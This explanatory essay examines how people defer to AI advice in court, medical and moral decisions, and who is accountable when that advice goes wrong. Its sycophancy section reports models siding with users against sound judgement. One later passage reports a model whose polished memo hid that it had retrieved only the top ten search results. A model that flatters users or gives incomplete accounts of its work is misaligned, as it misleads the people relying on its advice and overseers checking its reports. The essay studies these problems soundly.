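Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who could later identify both the advice and its source. People who remember advice may be the ones who gave it the most weight, so the effect across all participants was probably smaller. But later research supports the main finding. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) studied 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced them about as much as an expert's. The advice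 failed to influence some decisions, especially those that rested on negative emotions. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human moral advisers more than AI, but still tended to move towards the AI's advice.

Following advice isn't necessarily a mistake. A magistrate might change a verdict because a model pointed out something important, or merely because the model recommended it, and only in the first case has the magistrate learned something. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to distinguish these two responses using everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

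One experiment tested whether it matters who gives the advice. Participants who thought it came from a philosopher trusted the adviser more than those who thought it came from ChatGPT, but they were no more persuaded. In another experiment, 490 people tried out a chatbot before it advised them on a moral dilemma. During the trial it gave some of them sensible answers and others absurd ones, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. The people who got absurd answers rated the chatbot as much less trustworthy, but there was no sign that its later advice persuaded them less.

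Landes and colleagues then varied the reasons given for the advice. All 663 participants got a recommendation to take the selfish option, such as selling the laptop online. It came with good reasons, with only a restatement of the facts, or with ridiculous reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated. On a 100-point scale, the recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards selfishness. Judging by the published averages, good reasons moved them about 10 points, but chance could explain the difference between the two. Ridiculous reasons moved people about 7 points away from selfishness. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, likewise found that participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a person.

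Landes and colleagues conclude that people check only whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. This fits their results, though a short restatement of the facts may also have prompted some people to think of good reasons themselves. Either way, a patient or defendant can't count on the person in charge to reject advice whose reasons are weak but not ridiculous.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

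Sometimes the best response to a hard case is to admit ignorance and adjourn the hearing or order another test. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to see whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit ignorance. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got these wrong.

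Participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the questions when no AI was available and 6% when they could consult the model. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. A later experiment also measured participants' confidence, and access to the model raised it from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

Another experiment, with 843 people, tested whether money would make participants more careful. Some earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, with a reminder before every question. In the table, the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and refusals.

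| Condition | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, no AI | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| No payment, AI available | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| Payment, no AI | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| Payment, AI available | 16% | 76% | 8% |

Under this payment rule, answering makes sense only for someone more than 50% sure. People without the AI lost an average of half a cent per question, while people with it lost 6 cents. In the unpaid groups, the share of right answers fell from 28% without the AI to 11% with it, so some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out, not just guessed when they would otherwise have said "I don't know".

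Payment helped a little. People asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. The same was true in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results. Without payment, the share of questions that people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

These results show how people respond to wrong advice but don't measure how often models give it. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered all but the hardest film questions correctly. Participants also had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, and trusting an assistant that has usually been right isn't foolish. A film quiz also doesn't involve a moral choice or any serious harm. But a judge who consults a model on an unusual case has no way of knowing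 whether it's one the model gets wrong, either. Most of the models in the kidney experiments hardly ever expressed indecision, so the judge wouldn't have found a warning in their advice.

### Siding with whoever tells the story

Models can also give bad advice through sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user even at the expense of sound judgement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had blamed the narrator in every post, but on average the models said the narrator was not at fault in 51% of them. *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier test of eight models, found an average of 42%, with a range from 18% to 65%.

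These rates could partly reflect leniency, since a model that rarely blames anyone will clear most narrators without favouring them. A better test is to give the model both sides' accounts of the same conflict. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does this with 1,591 pairs of accounts and counts how often a model clears both parties. A model that has to choose between "at fault" and "not at fault" may still clear both because it judges that neither was to blame. In a similar test, the self-rewarding Gemma 4 model sided with both narrators nearly half the time.

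Longer conversations seem to make the problem worse. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) tested models on romantic advice and found that they became more likely to accept the user's premises and moral stance as the conversation went on. Support for the user's moral stance rose much less with Gemini 3 Flash than with GPT-5 Mini.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how sycophancy affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers as 9% better in quality and trusted it more. The version published in Science in 2026 covered three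 experiments with 2,405 people. The Decoder, a news site, reports that knowing an answer came from an AI did not protect people from these effects.

The 2025 experiments compared two chatbots with each other, so they don't show whether people would have judged their conflicts better without a chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that sycophantic advice is harmful overall. The model used measurably sycophantic language, but talking to it brought people's choices closer together on average, made those choices more accurate where there was a right answer, and made people more confident. When the researchers made the model more sycophantic, people's choices converged less. A moderately sycophantic adviser may therefore improve decisions if it supplies useful information. The harm may be greatest in personal quarrels, where people badly want to be in the right.

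None of these experiments involved judges, who have less personally at stake than someone who has quarrelled with a friend. But a judge who writes "I'm inclined to detain this man, is that reasonable?" has shown the model which answer they prefer. The judge could instead describe the case without giving an opinion, or ask twice, once as though inclined to detain him and once as though inclined to release him.

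Developers could try to train sycophancy out of models, but Cheng and colleagues worry that they have little reason to, since users prefer sycophantic answers and their approval feeds back into training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests that sycophancy can arise before a model is trained on preferences. When one small model, SmolLM3 3B, learned to imitate example answers, the share of its answers that validated a narrator whom the forum had blamed rose from 5% to 62%. After preference training, the share in the finished model was 53%. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns that making a model less sycophantic may also make it respond less to a fact that ought to change its verdict, because models defer to users through the same general process by which they take in new information.

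### Deciding before seeing the advice

Explaining machine advice often fails to help people spot when it is wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that explanations can make people accept recommendations whether they are right or wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation can make the answer to a maze or a sum that easy to check, but it usually can't do the same for a judgement that a defendant is dangerous, because checking that means reading the case file.

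Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept the advice. In the simplest version, they record their own decision first. *AI Watchdog* reports that forcing designs reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But in the test closest to a court's work, three such designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

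How people are prompted to think also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Directing their attention to the plans' assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to their mental effort. But participants thought "what if" questions were more helpful. An office that let staff choose the design they liked could easily end up with a less effective one.

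Other designs change the advice itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes Miller's proposal that a system should give evidence for and against each option without recommending one. This would suit moral decisions, since a magistrate could see the case for release and the case for detention without learning which the model would recommend. It would also remove the bare recommendation, which accounted for most of the persuasive effect in the laptop experiment. Listing sources was associated with lower over-reliance in a question-answering task, and people defer less to models that say "I'm not sure" in the first person. Both of these results come from factual questions, and often no source can settle a moral question.

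Deciding before seeing the advice is a disadvantage when the adviser is more accurate than the person. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually give others' advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it when moving further would make them more accurate. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis may defend it against a system that is right far more often. This matters less in bail cases, where judges and tools have similar accuracy. Recording the first decision also lets a court see how often the advice changed the judge's mind and, where the outcome is known, whether the change was an improvement.

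## Who answers for the decision

A record of how machine advice changed a judge's mind is useful to the court, but the defendant also needs someone to answer for the result. Accountability here means that the person affected can demand reasons for a verdict, contest it before someone who can change it, and hold someone liable if it was wrong. Whoever is liable may have to pay compensation, face discipline or lose their job.

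### A judge, a score and an outside company

Judges do well on reasons and appeals but much worse on liability. They usually have to explain their rulings, and a higher court can overturn a ruling that the explanation doesn't support. But US judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their rulings, so someone they wrongly jail may win release but can't get damages from the judge. The usual defence of this rule is that judges who feared lawsuits would favour whichever side was more likely to sue. Judges can still face discipline, impeachment and, in states that elect them, defeat at the next election. Doctors have no such immunity, and patients can sue them for negligence.

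A validated risk score, one that researchers have checked against the outcomes of past cases, comes with reasons only if its formula is public. A defendant can ask the judge to disregard the score but can't appeal against the formula itself. Suing the designer hasn't worked well either. New Jersey released a man before trial, and prosecutors later charged him with killing Christian Rodgers. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that had developed the Public Safety Assessment, the risk score that the state's courts used. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected her claim, partly because the score wasn't a product under the state's product liability law.

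It can be even harder to hold anyone to account for a decision when an official consults a language model run by an outside company. The model will write reasons on request, but they may leave out a factor that changed the verdict. The official can submit the case again, but the company may have replaced the model by then, and nobody there reviews complaints from patients or prisoners. If the verdict was wrong, the official can blame the model, the office can blame the official, and the company can point to its terms of use. The person affected has no contract with the company and may not know that the official consulted a model.

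### Whether learning machines leave a gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from data create a "responsibility gap". He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can roughly predict and control it. The maker of a lift fixes its behaviour in advance, and an operator who ignores the manual takes on the blame. But a learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote. Matthias concluded that if it does harm that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen, it would be unfair to blame either of them.

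Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose the wrong target. The officer who sent it didn't order the killing and couldn't have predicted it. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons. The same reasoning would rule out letting a language model jail people on its own.

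Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Someone who lets a dog of unknown temper loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though they couldn't have predicted which child it would hurt. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that people already hold one another responsible flexibly, for example by demanding an explanation or a change of conduct, without first proving that the person controlled every detail. This reply works well for errors that somebody could have measured. A county that buys a tool with 65% accuracy knows that about 35 of every 100 predictions will be wrong, so it can answer for buying it. The reply is less convincing for a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed.

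Others accept that the gap exists and propose ways to fill it. One is strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was at fault, as the law often does with defective goods. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and damage to property or data, so it would help an injured patient more than a prisoner who was wrongly refused parole. John Danaher objected in 2016 that compensation doesn't satisfy the wish to see a wrongdoer punished. That objection may matter after a killing, but a prisoner wrongly refused parole probably cares more about being released than about seeing someone punished.

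Maximilian Kiener has suggested that people can also take on responsibility voluntarily. The head of a parole board, for example, could promise in advance to answer for every recommendation the board's software makes. The promise would be worth something only if the head could change the software or stop using it.

### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in her 2019 paper on "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the company that made it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had only minutes to work out what was happening, and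 the automation had left them with little practice for such a moment, but much of the public blame fell on them.

A hospital could easily put a doctor in the same position. Suppose a model makes 60 recommendations and a doctor has three hours to approve them, but checking one file properly takes 15 minutes. The doctor has time to check 12 files properly, so there is an 80% chance that a mistake is in one of the other 48, which the doctor will also sign. The managers who set the timetable had more control over that mistake than the doctor did, but a patient who complains will probably start with the doctor, whose name is on the form.

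### Loomis and the secret formula

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the best-known US ruling on risk scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied heavily on the human making the decision. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He scored as high risk on all three scales of COMPAS, the commercial reoffending score. The trial judge cited this, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. The two sentences came to 11 years, six of them in confinement.

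Loomis argued that he couldn't test the accuracy of his COMPAS score because its formula was a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report and offer other evidence that the score was wrong. But checking the answers doesn't reveal how much each one counts, as Glenn Rodríguez found when he challenged his COMPAS score in New York. The court also rejected Loomis's arguments that COMPAS judged him by a group's statistics and that it took his sex into account.

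The court did limit how Wisconsin judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that some studies suggest the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that it wasn't designed for sentencing.

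These limits are harder to enforce than they look. COMPAS relies mostly on criminal history, and Loomis's report listed 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The judge's other reasons also included his history, so the score and the "independent" reasons were partly based on the same facts. The trial judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted that the score carried little or no weight. That may be true, but nobody can test it, because the judge can't sentence Loomis again without having seen the score. In fairness to the court, Loomis didn't argue that the other reasons were too weak to support his sentence.

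### When a score counts as the decision

EU law deals more directly with cases where each party can pass responsibility to another. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face a decision with legal or similarly serious effects that is based solely on automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that the law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still insist on human involvement and contest the decision. Police and criminal courts mostly fall under a separate directive with a similar rule.

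The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by producing a score and leaving the final decision to a bank clerk. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). After a lender refused her a loan, a German woman asked the credit agency SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case noted that, on that view, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the decision because it hadn't made it, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how the score worked.

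The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when clients give the score a "determining role" (press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), this rested on the German court's factual finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

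But a high rate of agreement doesn't always show that officials' decisions depend on a score. Suppose they refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If they would have refused 90 of them without seeing the score, it changed little, but if they would have refused only 50, it accounts for nearly half of the refusals. The randomised trial in Dane County made this kind of comparison, and the judge mostly agreed with the score's recommendations even without seeing them. A hospital that wants to know whether its software has a determining role would need to find out what its doctors decide when they don't use it.

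The court went further after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* notes that the company that produced the credit rating must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but doesn't have to publish its algorithm. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority can examine the material and weigh the interests on each side, whereas in Loomis's case nobody outside the company had to see the formula.

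The judgment also suggests that a company could explain a decision by telling the person how different data would have changed the result. This would suit language models because, although they have no short formula to disclose, an office can run them again with one fact changed.

### Duties that start in 2027

The EU's AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, which include tools that help courts apply the law to the facts of a case, tools that assess the risk of reoffending, and systems for emergency medical triage. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it. The office using it must choose overseers with the training and authority for the job, who must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. A doctor who has three minutes per file could hardly do all of this, so the duty would fall partly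 on whoever sets the doctor's schedule.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates have until 2 August 2028. Since February 2025, however, the EU has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime.

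This scheme is hard to apply to general language models, because a chatbot's developer may not have intended it for courts or hospitals. Under the Act, an organisation that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use takes on the developer's duties. A hospital that started ranking emergency patients with an ordinary chatbot could therefore become responsible for testing and documenting a model whose inner workings it can't see.

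### Judges who use AI themselves

US federal courts have no public rules for judges' own use of AI. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports that an internal task force issued interim guidance in July 2025 that warned against delegating core judicial functions to AI, but the courts haven't published it. In the survey of 112 federal judges, about 20% formally banned AI in their chambers, 18% discouraged it and nearly a quarter had no official policy. California's statewide rule lets each court ban generative AI.

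Some rule is clearly needed, because two federal judges have acknowledged that their staff used AI to draft orders that contained invented material. One order contained made-up quotations attributed to the defendants and listed motions to dismiss as denied when the court had granted them.

Other countries have been more explicit about who answers. In England and Wales, guidance first issued by senior judges in December 2023 makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling by a judge who had consulted ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's medical fees. It let the ruling stand because the judge had used ChatGPT only after reaching a decision, but it held that AI must never replace a judge's own reasoning. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own language model for sentencing, at a cost of more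 than $7 million. No outside company would then be involved, but the court would have to answer for the model.

In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit raised the issue in a footnote to *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* (2026), which reversed a trial judge who had struck down a Texas ban on paying people to collect votes. Judge Edith Jones wrote that the trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI for some work on a Texas election case, though she acknowledged that it might not have been this one. Quoting a senator, she wrote that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", and added that the public mustn't get the impression that judges outsource their judgment.

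Legal Tech Monitor's *A curious footnote misses the point on judicial use of AI* (2026) objects that the interview shows the judge using AI wisely and responsibly. The footnote gives no evidence that AI caused a mistake. The Fifth Circuit also decided the legal questions afresh, so it could correct any error without knowing its source. But a judge can use AI well and still leave the parties unsure whether and how it was used. One sentence about this in the original ruling would have removed the uncertainty.

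Judges could reply that they don't disclose what their clerks wrote either, and that they need privacy to think. A court could protect that privacy by keeping its own record of AI use and opening it only when a party shows a good reason. Ho and Martin want contracts that stop AI companies from keeping judges' prompts, because a company might later appear before the same judge. Under such contracts, the court would have to store the record itself.

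### What the developers allow

The companies that run the leading models have different rules on whether a magistrate such as Reyes may ask a model for advice on bail. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using its models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, including decisions to detain, sentence or release someone early. Courts may still use them for legal research. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

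OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in areas such as law, medicine and migration without human review. They also require OpenAI's approval for law enforcement uses, but don't make clear whether a bail hearing counts as one. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits automated decisions made without human supervision if they seriously harm people's rights. This rule seems to allow Reyes to consult Google's model and then make the decision.

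Anthropic permits medical uses such as setting a patient's place on a waiting list only if a qualified person meaningfully reviews the recommendation and has the authority to change it, and the patient knows that AI was involved. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explains that an earlier version of the policy applied its high-risk requirements only when a model's output was consumer-facing. The current policy doesn't require human review for some decisions that are wholly in the person's favour, such as granting access to a healthcare programme. That is sensible when approving one patient doesn't reduce what is available to others. But if a programme has only ten places, ten unreviewed approvals will fill it, and a doctor who then reviews the eleventh applicant's case will have no place to offer.

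These policies help, but they give a patient or defendant little to rely on. They are agreements between a company and its customers, so the usual penalty for breaking one is losing access to the model, which does nothing for the person the decision harmed. Anthropic can agree different terms with some government customers, and OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners. Under Anthropic's policy, the qualified reviewer also "remains responsible" for the decision. That is fair if the reviewer has enough time and information. Otherwise, the reviewer takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching, as in the crumple zone that Elish described.

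### One patient's appeal

Suppose Novak, a patient with heart failure, applies for a place on a hospital's treatment programme. Her doctor, Sandhu, asks a language model to read her file and recommend whether to accept her. The model recommends refusal because of poor kidney function, and Sandhu agrees. Six weeks later Novak asks for a review, because a recent test shows that her kidneys have recovered. The table shows what the hospital must have recorded for the review to be effective.

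| Record | What Novak can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether a rerun tests the same system |
| Full prompt, including hidden instructions from the software's developer | Whether the wording pushed the model towards refusal |
| Every document the model received, and how the software chose them | Whether the model ever had the new test result |
| The output of every run | Whether somebody picked one answer out of several |
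| Alternatives that the prompt and the doctor considered | Whether anyone thought of waiting for another test |
| Sandhu's own view before and after, with reasons and time spent | Whether Sandhu reviewed the advice or only signed it |

The list of documents matters most in this case. The hospital's software had passed on only the ten that it ranked as most relevant, and the new test wasn't among them. Such an omission is realistic. When Ho and Martin had Claude Fable 5 analyse 88,800 public comments, it wrote a polished memo in 18 minutes, but it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search. They found this out by inspecting the steps the model had taken, which weren't visible in the memo.

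The hospital now runs the case again, 20 times with the original documents and 20 times with the new test added. The model recommends refusal 18 times without the test and 6 times with it, so leaving the test out probably changed the recommendation. If the company had already withdrawn that version of the model, the hospital could run only the new version. If that version recommended refusal 6 times out of 20 with the test included, either the test or the update could explain the change. Running it without the test as well would show whether the test affects the new version's recommendations, but not whether it affected the old version's. A hospital should therefore make sure that it can use the old version until the time for appeals has run out.

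The office also needs to keep its records long enough to answer a challenge. The AI Act will require offices to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but a challenge can take years. The woman who challenged SCHUFA complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU did not rule until December 2023.

A second problem is that the prompt offered only "accept" and "refuse". Sandhu could have repeated the kidney test and decided two weeks later, but nobody had given the model that option or written down a reason for rejecting it. The hospital has to record the alternatives when the decision is made, because asking the model afterwards what else it considered would only produce new text.

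Reruns can show what changed the recommendation, but not whether Novak should get the place. A second doctor who hasn't seen the recommendation should decide that after reading the whole file. The same records help show who is liable. If Sandhu had an hour and ignored a test result in the file, Sandhu is mostly at fault. If the hospital allowed three minutes per patient, the hospital is mostly at fault. If the supplier had promised that the software read every document, Novak's lawyer should probably pursue a claim against the supplier first.
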